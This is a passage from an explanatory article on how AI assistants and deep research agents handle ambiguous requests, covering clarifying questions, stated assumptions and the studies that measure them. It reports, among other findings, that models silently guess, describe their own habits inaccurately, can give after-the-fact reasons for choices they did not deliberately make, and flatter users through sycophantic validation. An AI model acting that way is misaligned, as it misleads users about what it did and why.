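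In another example, "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent". DR Tulu's answer still covered sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The rewording left hardly any gap, so an agent that missed it would not have done worse.

The experiment also ended with the report. If it had continued, a biologist who read about the two systems could have replied "I meant *Duddingtonia flagrans*" and received a better second version. In the cost model, stating an assumption is useful only when it leads to a correction like this one, so the comparison measured the damage from wrong guesses without giving users a chance to correct them.

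Stating assumptions could still do harm. An agent that notices two readings may try to cover both and give each half the space, as DR Tulu seems to have done with the fungi. To measure the effect, an experimenter would have to fix the request and the guess, add a note stating the assumption to a random half of the reports, and let users respond. Until someone runs that experiment, the more useful lesson is about *p*, the chance that the guess is right. If agents mostly notice gaps where *p* is low, those are also the gaps where a question is most likely to be worth asking.

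### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

An Unaware run could mean that the model can't detect the gap or that it doesn't look for one when it has a task to do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by asking ten models to answer 1,000 short factual questions and, in a separate test, to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Of these questions, 575 had several possible readings. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

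GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when it had to answer them, it asked a clarifying question about only 0.3%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 80.3% and 0.5%. The model that asked most often, a Claude Haiku, did so for 4.9%.

The models were worse at recognising ambiguity than these figures suggest, because they also saw it where there was none. GPT-4.1 called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4o 62%. Averaged over clear and ambiguous questions, their accuracy was about 62% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. An assistant that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would bother users about more than half of their clear questions. So models would have to recognise ambiguity more accurately, as well as act on what they recognise.

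The rates of asking also need some caution. The models had instructions to answer, which doesn't encourage questions. A language model sorted the replies, and its labels are slightly inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, yet it classed only 91.7% as an answer and nothing else. Even with an error of several percentage points, asking would still be far rarer than recognition. The models are also old, and the paper lists the Claude versions as 3.5 in one place and 4.5 in another.

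Su and Cardie also had no category for answers that state an assumption, which matters more for mixed strategies. They would have counted "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" as a plain answer, even though it states which version it assumes. Their results therefore show that models seldom ask, but not how often they guess without stating the assumption.

Half of the tests included Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The passages made most answers more accurate, but they also made clarifying questions, which were already rare, less frequent. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and GPT-4o stopped asking. GPT-4o also labelled fewer of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, 62.4% instead of 80.3%, although a few models improved. Su and Cardie think the passages mainly signal that an answer exists. A deep research agent could have the same problem at step 2. Once it has found fifty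 articles on buying electric bikes, the courier request may look clear. That is a reason to check for gaps before the first search, and perhaps again afterwards, since one of the articles might mention leasing.

When the models recognised an ambiguity, they tended to attribute it to several people or things sharing a name. Human annotators pointed to missing scope much more often. This fits the deep research results, where all three agents were Unaware in at least 93% of ResearchQA runs that lacked only the scope.

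People also often guess without asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared language models with people in dialogues where an "architect" gives instructions such as "that but on the other side". The people rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. They guessed, and some misunderstandings had to be cleared up later. The models sometimes asked straight away. Guessing is reasonable when a partner can see each move and object to it within seconds, but the courier manager may not see anything for half an hour.

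Su and Cardie suspect that training explains the models' behaviour. Developers train assistants partly on ratings of their replies, and if raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, the assistant learns to answer without asking. Su and Cardie's experiment doesn't test this explanation, but models from different developers handle missing information differently, which suggests that developers' choices affect the behaviour.

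### Habits that differ between models

In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the same 86 everyday tasks, three times each. The models could search the web, run code and ask questions of a simulated user, who had a goal and private details that the opening request left out. The user could also ask for up to two revisions. A language model then labelled each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, including whether the model asked questions before its first answer, after it, both or never.

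One task was to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. An assistant can also deal with a gap this way, by covering all the likely answers, if there are only three or four and each takes a paragraph. This works less well for the courier report, which has sixteen possible versions.

Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions when information was missing, although their smaller versions did so less. Qwen and Google models more often filled the gap without asking or saying so. Song and colleagues mention a traveller without a car who books a room based on an itinerary, then finds out that the itinerary requires driving.

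The GPT models look better in these results than in the deep research results. The newer versions may be better at this, but the tasks also differ. Most people would notice that a request about "a tablet" doesn't specify the device, but only a specialist might notice that the name of a fungus is missing. The models in *AgentHabit* also had a tool for asking the user, which may have prompted them to ask.

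The habits were fairly stable. Song and colleagues built two profiles of each model, each from a different half of the tasks, and a model's first profile was closest to its own second profile about 90% of the time. Models' descriptions of their own habits were a poor guide to what they did, matching their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 aspects, compared with a third for random choice.

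The habits were also hard to change with instructions. The experimenters told two Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour they used least. The smaller model went from filling its text with decorative symbols in 3% of runs to doing so in 97%. But its rarest way of handling missing information stayed at 1.6% of runs, and the larger model's rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. An instruction such as "always say what you have assumed" may therefore do little for some models, though this test covered only one model family and each model's rarest behaviour. Training the smaller Gemma on records of Claude Opus 5 at work also didn't bring its overall profile measurably closer to Claude's.

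### Methods for deciding when to ask

Imitation may fail because a record of an assistant asking a question doesn't show how much the question helped. Several recent methods give the model a more direct signal of a question's value.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses only a prompt to make a model ask when a request is unclear. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish a difficult task from an unclear one. A model might report low confidence in the courier report because there are hundreds of bikes to compare or because it can't tell whether to compare prices or leases, and only the second is a reason to ask. Matsnev therefore has the model give two numbers at every step, its confidence in its next action and its "request uncertainty". Request uncertainty is 0 if the request settles everything, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated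 preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The model must ask if it is 0.5 or higher.

He tested five models on online shopping and simulated household chores, after removing details from half of the tasks. He scored their decisions about whether to ask with F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were needed) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks that led to a question). The average F1 was 0.68 on the chores, up from 0.39 with a prompt that asked for one confidence score, and 0.46 on shopping, up from 0.18.

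But a model that asked on every task would score about 0.67, since half of the tasks are incomplete. The method barely beats that on the chores and falls well short of it on shopping. The share of correct decisions averages 68% for the chores and 49% for shopping, compared with about 50% for always asking. The shopping results range from 72% for GLM-4.7 to 21% for GPT-OSS-120B. So the second number can help, but not with every model. With it, the share of tasks completed also fell from 28.6% to 27.0% across all the test sets, including some without removed details. Matsnev found that models spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and then little on the action.

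Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate small model, the clarifier, to watch an agent at work. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as looking up an order, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward for a question is

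(1/*L*) × [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)]

Here *P* is the probability that the model assigns to a written statement of what the user really wants, such as "lease ten cargo bikes in Rotterdam", and *L* is the length of that statement in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the manager's answer raises the average probability per token (the geometric mean) from 0.40 to 0.50, the reward is log(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.22. The reward is zero if the clarifier asks nothing and can be negative if the exchange is distracting, so the clarifier learns to ask only when it expects the answer to help. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions. If it had revealed them more freely, the clarifier could have earned the reward by asking vague questions.

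Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate on customer-service tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was slightly lower than with no questions. In a test with one of the agents, a clarifier trained on another model's ratings of question quality also did worse than asking no questions, so well-phrased questions don't necessarily help.

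Most of the gain came from airline tasks, where the success rate rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 for retail. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gain there amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent. When the agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B, giving it the user's full goal at the start raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18%, so asking questions could not have prevented most of its failures.

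This method also has the same weakness as choosing questions by information gain, because a question about the bikes' colour could receive a reward even if it changed nothing in the report. The reward also includes no penalty for taking up the manager's time.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train the assistant itself with a method called CIGAsk. Besides a reward for the final answer, it has one reward for asking good questions and another for asking at the right time. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a frozen copy of the model. A copy that changed during training would make the reward drift. The second depends on whether the training data label the request as ambiguous:

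| Request | Assistant asks | Assistant doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A question about a financial table is ambiguous if, for example, it asks for an amount without giving the year. The trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct wording. An earlier version, which had only imitated examples of clarifying conversations, never asked for clarification and scored 0.581. An untrained version that could choose when to ask did so more often for clear questions (41%) than for ambiguous ones (33%).

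The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Among 1,000 questions with that mix, it would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous questions and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. If real users also send mostly clear requests, they would quickly notice the unnecessary questions.

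| Method | Signal for asking | Training | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsnev | The model's own rating of how unclear the request is | None | Ask or act |
| Deng and colleagues | Higher probability of the user's true goal | Reinforcement learning for a separate clarifier | Ask or stay silent |
| Li and colleagues | Higher probability of the correct answer, plus a reward for timing | Reinforcement learning for the assistant | Think, ask or answer |

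None of these methods gives the assistant the option of stating an assumption. Matsnev's comes closest, because the model has to explain in writing what the request leaves open, and an assistant could show that explanation to the user. But his rule has the model ask a question whenever it has a serious doubt. CIGAsk might even train models not to state assumptions, because it scores answers by their overlap with the correct wording. If the correct answer is three words long and the assistant adds an eight-word note about the year it assumed, the score could fall from 1 to 0.43.

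Adding the option would require changing both the reward and the simulated user. In both training methods, the simulated user only answers questions, so a stated assumption would be neither corrected nor rewarded. Having the simulated user read the note and object when it's wrong would fix this. But if it caught every error, *d* would be 1, and the assistant would learn to state assumptions in cases where a real manager skimming the report would have needed a question.

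## Writing assumptions so that users can correct them

The assistant chooses where to put each guess, how to word it and when to show it. These choices affect how often a manager who skims notices a wrong guess and how much work it takes to correct, though she will miss some whatever the assistant does.

### Where the assumption appears

Take the guess that the company will buy its bikes. The assistant can state it in a line before the draft:

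> I have assumed that you will buy the bikes.

The manager probably won't miss this, but she hasn't seen the report yet and may not realise how much of it depends on that line.

The assistant can also put a list after the draft:

> Assumptions: couriers ride in the Netherlands; purchase, not lease; €4,000 per bike; written for the managing director.

The manager may not read as far as page 20. If she does, she will have the context to judge each item. But if the second item is wrong, she will already have spent half an hour on the wrong report, which still has to be redone.

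A comment can sit beside the passage it affects, here a table of resale values:

> These figures matter only if you buy. For a lease, this table would compare monthly rates.

She sees the comment just when the assumption matters, and she may be able to have that one table redone. However, a comment has to be attached to a passage, and a report on buying has no passage about who pays when someone steals a leased bike. A manager who reads only the summary won't see the comment.

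In an editable field, the assumption becomes a setting above the report:

> Country: [Netherlands]  Buy or lease: [Buy]  Budget per bike: [€4,000]  Reader: [Managing director]

Users can read four short fields quickly and change "Buy" to "Lease" with one click. For the long report, that click saves them only the typing, because the assistant still has to do 45 minutes of new research. Fields help most with choices like the budget, where the assistant only has to rebuild a table.

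Finally, the assistant can write two versions that differ in one choice:

> Buying: forty cargo bikes cost €160,000, plus repairs. Leasing: the same bikes cost €5,200 a month, repairs included.

The manager can hardly use this without noticing the choice, so the detection rate is close to 1. The right version already exists, so redoing the work takes almost no time. Reading takes longer, however. If comparing the versions takes three extra minutes, that is much less than the 9.35 minutes for a stated assumption in the long report, and one minute more than a question. But the number of versions doubles with every gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* keeps the number small in its sample instruction for ambiguous requests, which is to ask one to three questions or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions.

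### Wording the manager can reject

An assumption can be in the right place and still be useless:

> This report reflects certain assumptions about your procurement approach and operating context.

The manager can't object to this, because it would be true of any report she might have wanted. Compare:

> I have assumed you will buy the bikes rather than lease them. Leasing would change the recommended model and the cost tables on pages 6 to 9, but not the legal section. If you reply "lease", I will redo those pages in about 20 minutes.

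This version states the choice, so she can check it against what she knows. It also states the rejected alternative, which matters if she has never thought about leasing. It describes what would change, so she can judge whether a correction is worth the wait, and she doesn't have to work out what to write. It takes about 12 seconds to read, the same as the note in the cost model.

A note that repeats the user's own words may not show which meaning the assistant chose. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical analyst who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The assistant counts units and answers five. The analyst wanted the number of different products, which was two, but he skims the explanation and accepts the answer. A note such as "I counted returned items" would have kept the ambiguity,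 because "items" can mean either. "I counted units, so three returns of one product count as three" would have given him a specific assumption to reject. After watching 22 professional analysts check AI-written analyses, Gu and colleagues recommend that designers make the assistant's assumptions about the data visible.

### Which assumption goes first

An assistant that states every guess can easily list thirty, such as that the report is in English, prices include VAT, the couriers are adults, and the bikes stay outside overnight. If the assumed budget is 24th on the list, the manager may stop reading before she gets there.

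The cost model suggests an order. Noticing a wrong guess replaces the harm *h* with the redo cost *f*, so the most it can save, on average, is

(1 − *p*) × (*h* − *f*)

With the earlier figures for the four gaps, this comes to 16.5 minutes for the budget, 3 minutes each for the reader and the choice between buying and leasing, and 0.3 minutes for the country. The budget comes first even though an unnoticed mistake about leasing wastes the same hour, because correcting the leasing mistake in a finished report takes most of that hour anyway.

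Suppose the manager catches 95% of wrong guesses at the top of the list and 50% at the bottom. Moving the budget assumption from the bottom to the top saves her 7.4 minutes on average, while moving the country from the top to the bottom adds about eight seconds. The country hardly needs its own line, since the title can include it, as in "Electric bikes for couriers in the Netherlands".

The assistant could then separate guesses that might change the recommendation from those that affect only the presentation, and collapse the second group under a heading. It should leave out any guess that almost every user would take for granted.

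### Editable assumptions in data analysis

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two systems built around assumptions that users can edit. Before building them, the researchers watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a plugin that ran its code. Of the 301 messages these people sent, 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. Participants often had to infer the assumption from the code, and several wanted an undo button.

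Both new systems used GPT-4 Turbo and let the user edit assumptions before the AI wrote the code that depended on them:

- **Stepwise** split the task into small goals. For each goal it displayed a few assumptions, each paired with an action, then wrote and ran the code, and then went on to the next goal.
- **Phasewise** covered the whole task at once, in three phases. First came assumptions about each relevant column of the data and about the output, then a plan, then the code.

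Suppose a user asks for the five best-rated Nivea products, and the dataset lists Nivea's sub-brands under separate names. In either system, the user could correct the assumption about brand names before the AI calculated anything.

The baseline was an ordinary chat that also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit the list, and the code ran immediately. They had to write another message to change anything. So the experiment compared two ways of correcting stated assumptions and provides no evidence about unstated ones.

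Eighteen people from a research university, all regular Python users, did two tasks with each system in a balanced order. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had altered the data so that every task contained two problems the AI would get wrong without help. Participants had 15 minutes per task. If they declared a task finished while a problem remained, the experimenter gave them a hint.

| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
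|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks (of 36) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints about remaining problems | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time | 543 s | 588 s | 658 s |

Neither the hints nor the times differed significantly, and too few tasks were unfinished to compare. Participants reported feeling more in control with both new systems than with the chat, and finding it easier to step in and fix something and to check the result. They did not rate steering as significantly easier, and they found the amount of information in Phasewise more overwhelming than in the chat.

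The experiment therefore supports a claim about how correction feels. Participants declared 31 of the 108 tasks finished too early, and a study of this size could easily miss a real drop from 13 hints to 8. The new systems also let users edit code and ask side questions about the data, which participants did often, so some of the better ratings may have nothing to do with editable assumptions.

One participant reported being more critical of the assumptions when they were editable, and said it was easier to "just go with it" when the list was fixed. But five of the 18 participants sometimes preferred to steer the AI in ordinary language. One of them knew how a message would affect the AI, but not how an edited assumption would. Another worried about phrasing entries properly when the system expected structured input, and felt less self-critical in the chat.

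The editing also had technical faults. A change near the top made the system regenerate everything below it and discard any edits there, so some participants avoided early corrections. The model also sometimes failed to apply an edited assumption. For the courier report, the safer design is probably a field for each main choice, a normal reply box, and marks on the pages that changed.

### Faster checks, the same missed errors

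More recent evidence casts doubt on whether displaying assumptions increases the detection rate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the unmodified agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, although pricing differs for state residents.

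The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers with a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, 52% with a text with linked evidence, and 39% with a flowchart. But they also took the longest with the checklist, and differences between the tasks used for each summary may explain part of the gap in recognition.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the agent's normal record of its steps, with links between them. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the normal record, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it. The percentages and average ratings imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting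 two fewer correct answers. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error instead of 271, although with so few cases this could be chance. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

If the courier manager caught wrong guesses at that rate, about 54%, a stated assumption in the short report would take 6.2 minutes on average, three times as long as a question. She might well do better, because many of the study's errors were mistakes in carrying out the task, which a list of assumptions wouldn't reveal. Participants were also checking someone else's request, so they couldn't know whether the family lived in Washington, and several said that the assumptions would be more useful in their own work. The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks beside the requirements, which appeared whenever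 the agent recorded success, even if it was wrong.

Still, users may accept any listed assumption because it sounds plausible, without checking whether it is true in their case. One participant explained, "The assumptions make sense to me as well. So I'm going to go ahead." Buying is also a plausible assumption for a courier company, but the manager has to check whether it is true of hers, and naming the alternative may prompt her to do so. A more forceful remedy is to quiz users on the assumptions behind a plan, as in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

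Participants also asked for features that neither display had. Three wanted to edit the requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes, and one in the second study wanted the most important assumptions first. Two became suspicious when the list was very short or empty. An assistant that shows only its top three assumptions should therefore say that there are more and where to find them.

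### Before, during or after the work

For a long report, a well-worded note helps little once the research is done, but the assistant could send it at the start. Suppose it writes "I'll assume that you want to buy" and begins without waiting. If the manager replies "lease" while it is still collecting traffic rules, the correction takes her about a minute instead of 45. A stated assumption then takes 1 minute on average instead of 9.35, half as long as a question. If she sees the note in time in only half of cases, and otherwise finds it with the finished report, the average is 5.2 minutes.

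OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a sample instruction with the opposite timing, for developers who want an agent to interrupt less. The agent should "decide what the most reasonable assumption is, proceed with it, and document it" when it has finished, instead of asking people to confirm assumptions. The guide's reason is that the agent can always adjust later.

That is true of a report, but not of an order. If the agent can spend the company's money, stating its assumption that the user wanted to buy does not help after it has paid €160,000 for forty bikes. In the same guide, OpenAI advises developers to set a much lower threshold of uncertainty for asking the user before a payment or a file deletion than before a search. A developer who copied only the sample instruction would leave out that exception.

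In OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, a sample instruction has the model ask only when missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask where earlier models would have assumed, and that developers who find this disruptive can tell it to prepare everything first and leave approval as the last step. For the bikes, the model would complete the order form and leave only the final click to the manager. *Using GPT-6.2* recommends making "reasonable, reversible assumptions", stating them, and stopping before anything irreversible or destructive. This explicitly requires assumptions to be reversible, a condition the GPT-5 instruction left implicit. All of this is advice to developers, and it isn't evidence that users notice what an agent documents.

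A user can also make an action irreversible. If the manager forwards the report to her finance director before she reaches the list of assumptions on the last page, the assistant can't undo that. So a guess that affects the recommendation belongs at the top of the finished report, even if the assistant already mentioned it at the start of the task. A sample instruction in the GPT-6.2 guidance says that progress updates collapse when the final answer appears. Repeating the assumption in the report keeps it visible if it was otherwise stated only in an update.

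### Whether the draft rests on the stated assumption

A correction helps only if the note accurately describes what the assistant did. If the preface gives a budget of €4,000 but the table stops at €3,000, the manager might confirm the budget and still get a table that leaves out bikes within it.

Magentic-UI's ticket prices show how an agent can make an assumption about the user without anything like a decision. For the Seattle Children's Museum, where one page displayed all the prices, the agent consistently treated the family as Washington residents. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it consistently treated them as non-residents. It seems to have taken whichever prices were easiest to reach. If someone had asked it afterwards why it chose the non-resident price, it could have given a sensible reason that had played no part in the choice.

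In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, or excessive affirmation of the user, and how models' replies relate to the assumptions they report about users. For example, a model may reassure someone who asks "Did I do something wrong?" because it treats the question as a request for comfort. Their method, Verbalized Assumptions, prompts a model for its three most likely descriptions of the user, or for scores from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including that the user wants emotional support and that the user is in the right.

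The scores were related to the replies. The more strongly a model assumed that the user wanted emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. To test for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an assumption's score from a model's internal activity. Each probe gives a direction **v** in that activity, and they added it while the model wrote:

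**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

**h** is the model's internal state, **h**′ is the altered state, and α sets the strength of the change, from −4 to 4. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants validation" generally made replies more validating, and weakening them made replies less so. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies more evasive. Effects on factual questions were small.

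So the directions linked to the reported assumptions can change how a model replies, but the experiment doesn't establish that a model holds one definite assumption and reports it when asked. Cheng and colleagues note that an unknown common cause, or related features of the language, could produce the same results, and they don't claim that the assumptions are beliefs. Many of the probes also predicted one model's scores from a different model's activity, so their success doesn't prove that a model has special insight into itself. Asking for the scores sometimes made the following reply more sycophantic, so a request to state assumptions can alter the draft.

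The link may also vary between models. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated part of the work with 300 requests for advice. In one deliberately altered model, the correlation between assumed need for emotional support and validation was close to zero (−0.02), and the assumption that the user was right predicted validation instead.

These assumptions are about what kind of response a person wants, and none of the experiments tested a note like "I have assumed that you will buy". A developer can test such a note more directly by running the courier request several times with "we want to buy" added and several times with "we want to lease". If the cost tables are the same in both sets, the assistant is ignoring the choice between buying and leasing. If the "buy" reports differ clearly from the original draft, that draft wasn't based on the assumption stated in the note.

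Cheng and colleagues suggest a dashboard where users could change a model's assumptions about them, but leave open how users would react to seeing those assumptions. Some of the assumptions would need changing. For questions phrased to invite reassurance, people who imagined asking an AI expected emotional support or encouragement in 58% of cases. When the question was for another person, people judged that the asker wanted it in 94% of cases. The two groups were asked about this in different words, which may explain part of the gap, but the models' scores were closer to 94%.

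The courier manager probably wouldn't mind reading "I have assumed that you want to buy." A more accurate note might be "I have assumed that you have already decided to buy and want arguments for it." She might deny this even if it were true, and the assistant would then replace a correct guess with a wrong one.

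## Asking a few questions before a long task

When an assistant guesses wrong in a short reply, the manager can see the mistake within seconds. In a long task, the guess affects everything the agent does before the manager sees a result. Suppose a deep research agent takes the courier request to be about buying. Its plan includes a comparison of five-year ownership costs, so it searches for purchase prices and resale values. Most of the pages it finds are about buying, and when a leasing offer turns up, the agent leaves it out of its notes because the plan doesn't cover leasing. It then has no material on leasing when it starts writing. The manager learns of the mistake half an hour later, when correcting it requires new research.

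A question takes her about two minutes to answer, whether the job lasts thirty seconds or thirty minutes. It is also easier to answer at the start, while she is still thinking about bikes, than ten minutes later, when she has moved on to her email. But the assistant has the least information about the subject at the start. Its fifth search might be the first to show that a subsidy covers purchased bikes but not leased ones, and therefore how much her answer matters.

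### How ChatGPT's deep research starts

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT in February 2025, with clarifying questions before the research began. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes three steps:

1. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4.1 asks the user about preferences, goals or constraints.
2. A model of the same kind combines the request and the answers into a longer, more detailed prompt.
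3. The deep research model receives that prompt, does the research and returns the report.

One model asks the user questions before any searching has been done, and then a different model searches without ever talking to the user. If the manager answers questions about the country and leasing but isn't asked about the budget, the second step could add a budget that she never sees.

OpenAI's deep research models for developers skip the first two steps. They are designed for complete prompts and start researching whatever they receive, unless the developer adds a step for asking the user questions. If a software company built a research tool for couriers on one of these models without that step, the manager's nine-word prompt would immediately start a job that can take tens of minutes.

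In February 2026, OpenAI added an editable research plan to ChatGPT's deep research and began letting users redirect the research while it runs. According to the current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT "may" ask clarifying questions before it begins. It also proposes a plan for the user to review, and the user can interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. The manager now has two or three chances to mention leasing before the report is finished, depending on whether ChatGPT asks questions. The help page has no figures on how often ChatGPT asks or how much the answers improve the report. The available measurements come from experiments with other agents.

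### One hundred research tasks, with and without questions

In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had seven models research the same 100 tasks twice, once alone and once with the option of asking the user questions. The tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, cover 22 fields, and each pairs a detailed query with an existing report. The detailed queries left little to ask about, so a language model shortened them by 10% to 90%. For example, one user wanted study notes on the Diamond Sutra that covered careers, marriage, parenting and several other subjects, but the shortened query mentions only "various aspects of life".

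The agents worked in three stages: planning, research and writing. They could stop to ask once during planning, up to three times during research and once before writing, with one or two questions each time. Before each stop, the model weighed the benefit of asking against the interruption. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the existing report, which the agent could not, and kept each answer under 50 words.

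Feng and colleagues then scored how closely the new report matched the existing one. The score, out of 100, is the average of five measures. Four compare the texts at different levels, from single sentences to the whole report, and the fifth is a language model's rating of how well the report covers the requests in the detailed query.

| Model | Score without questions | Gain with questions | Stops used (of 5) | Change in cost per report |
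|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | +3.37 | 1.32 | +$0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | +4.96 | 1.93 | +$1.233 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.45 | +6.43 | 3.41 | +$0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | +5.29 | 2.70 | +$0.039 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.55 | +7.97 | 1.08 | +$0.083 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | +5.71 | 3.10 | −$0.006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.81 | +10.96 | 4.62 | +$0.005 |

The average gain was 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). The weaker models tended to gain more, probably because they had more room to improve. Llama gained the most but still scored lower with questions than Grok did without them. More stops didn't reliably bring larger gains. Grok gained almost eight points from about one stop per report, while Gemini gained less from more than three.

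Claude's cost per report rose from $0.99 to $2.22, by far the largest increase, but the user's time would probably cost more. On the English tasks, the simulated user's replies averaged 103 to 127 tokens per stop, or roughly 75 to 95 words. A manager who types 40 words a minute would need about two minutes for each reply and about eleven minutes to answer all of Llama's questions.

Scores were higher with questions in 74.4% of the 700 comparisons and lower in 19.9%. In the rest, they differed by no more than half a point. Feng and colleagues conclude that the result depends on what an agent asks and how it uses the answers, not just on whether it can ask. That is plausible, but these figures don't show that asking questions made one report in five worse. An agent that researches the same request twice will run different searches and write a different report, so its score would change even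 if it asked nothing both times.

For two of the models, the paper reports separate averages for what appears to be the same set-up on the same 30 tasks, and these differ by 1.0 and 1.8 points. Differences of that size suggest that random variation changes a single report's score by something like eight points from run to run. If questions raised every report's score by exactly 6.39 points, but random variation in the difference had a standard deviation of eight points, about 20% of reports would still score lower with questions. Chance could therefore explain most or even all of the observed decreases.

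### Early, midway or just before writing

To study timing, Feng and colleagues took 30 of the tasks and two models that asked often, and allowed questions at only one stage.

| Questions allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| During planning | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| During research | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At all stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

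Llama gained 9.7 points when it could ask questions at every stage, and 8.8 when it could stop to ask only once, during planning. When it could stop up to three times, but only during research, it gained 4.2 points. An answer that arrives just before writing can change the report's structure and emphasis, but by then the agent has finished searching.

Gemini's scores fall in the same order, but the gap between planning and research is only half a point, well within the random variation between runs. Its planning stop accounted for 2.1 of its 4.7 points, so later questions may have been worth asking too. For the courier report, an agent might learn midway that lease contracts differ mainly in who insures the bikes, and then ask about insurance. If it had asked at the start, the manager might not have known why insurance mattered.

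Feng and colleagues also had two people answer Gemini's questions on ten tasks. The average score was 71.25 without questions, 76.76 with the people's answers and 78.42 with the simulated user's. The people's answers therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain that the simulated user's did. This is encouraging, but ten tasks is a very small sample, and the people were answering questions about someone else's request, with no deadline and no use for the finished report.

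### A user who knows the finished report

In *IDRBench*, GPT-5.1 answered the questions. It could always look up the answer in the existing report, and it didn't tire of replying. A manager who hasn't decided whether to buy or lease has no answer to look up, and by the fourth interruption she may give careless answers just to end the questions.

The simulated user also helped agents that asked poor questions. Its instructions were to guide the agent towards a report as similar as possible to the existing one, and to redirect questions about minor points to the main subject. If an agent had asked what colour the bikes should be, the user might have replied that colour didn't matter and that the report should compare leases for a fleet in Rotterdam. Some real managers would reply like that, but many would just name a colour. This may be one reason the number of stops mattered so little, since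 almost any question could lead to the most important information.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the simulated user gave away the report's findings. GPT-5.5 classed 97.9% of the simulated user's replies as statements of preference, and replacing the user's information with a summary 10% to 20% as long hardly changed the scores. So the simulated user wasn't supplying the findings, but it had more exact preferences than most people do before they have read anything.

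The score also measures how close a new report is to one particular report, which Feng and colleagues describe as one reasonable outcome among several. A new report that argued better from newer sources could lose points for being different, and the score doesn't measure factual accuracy.

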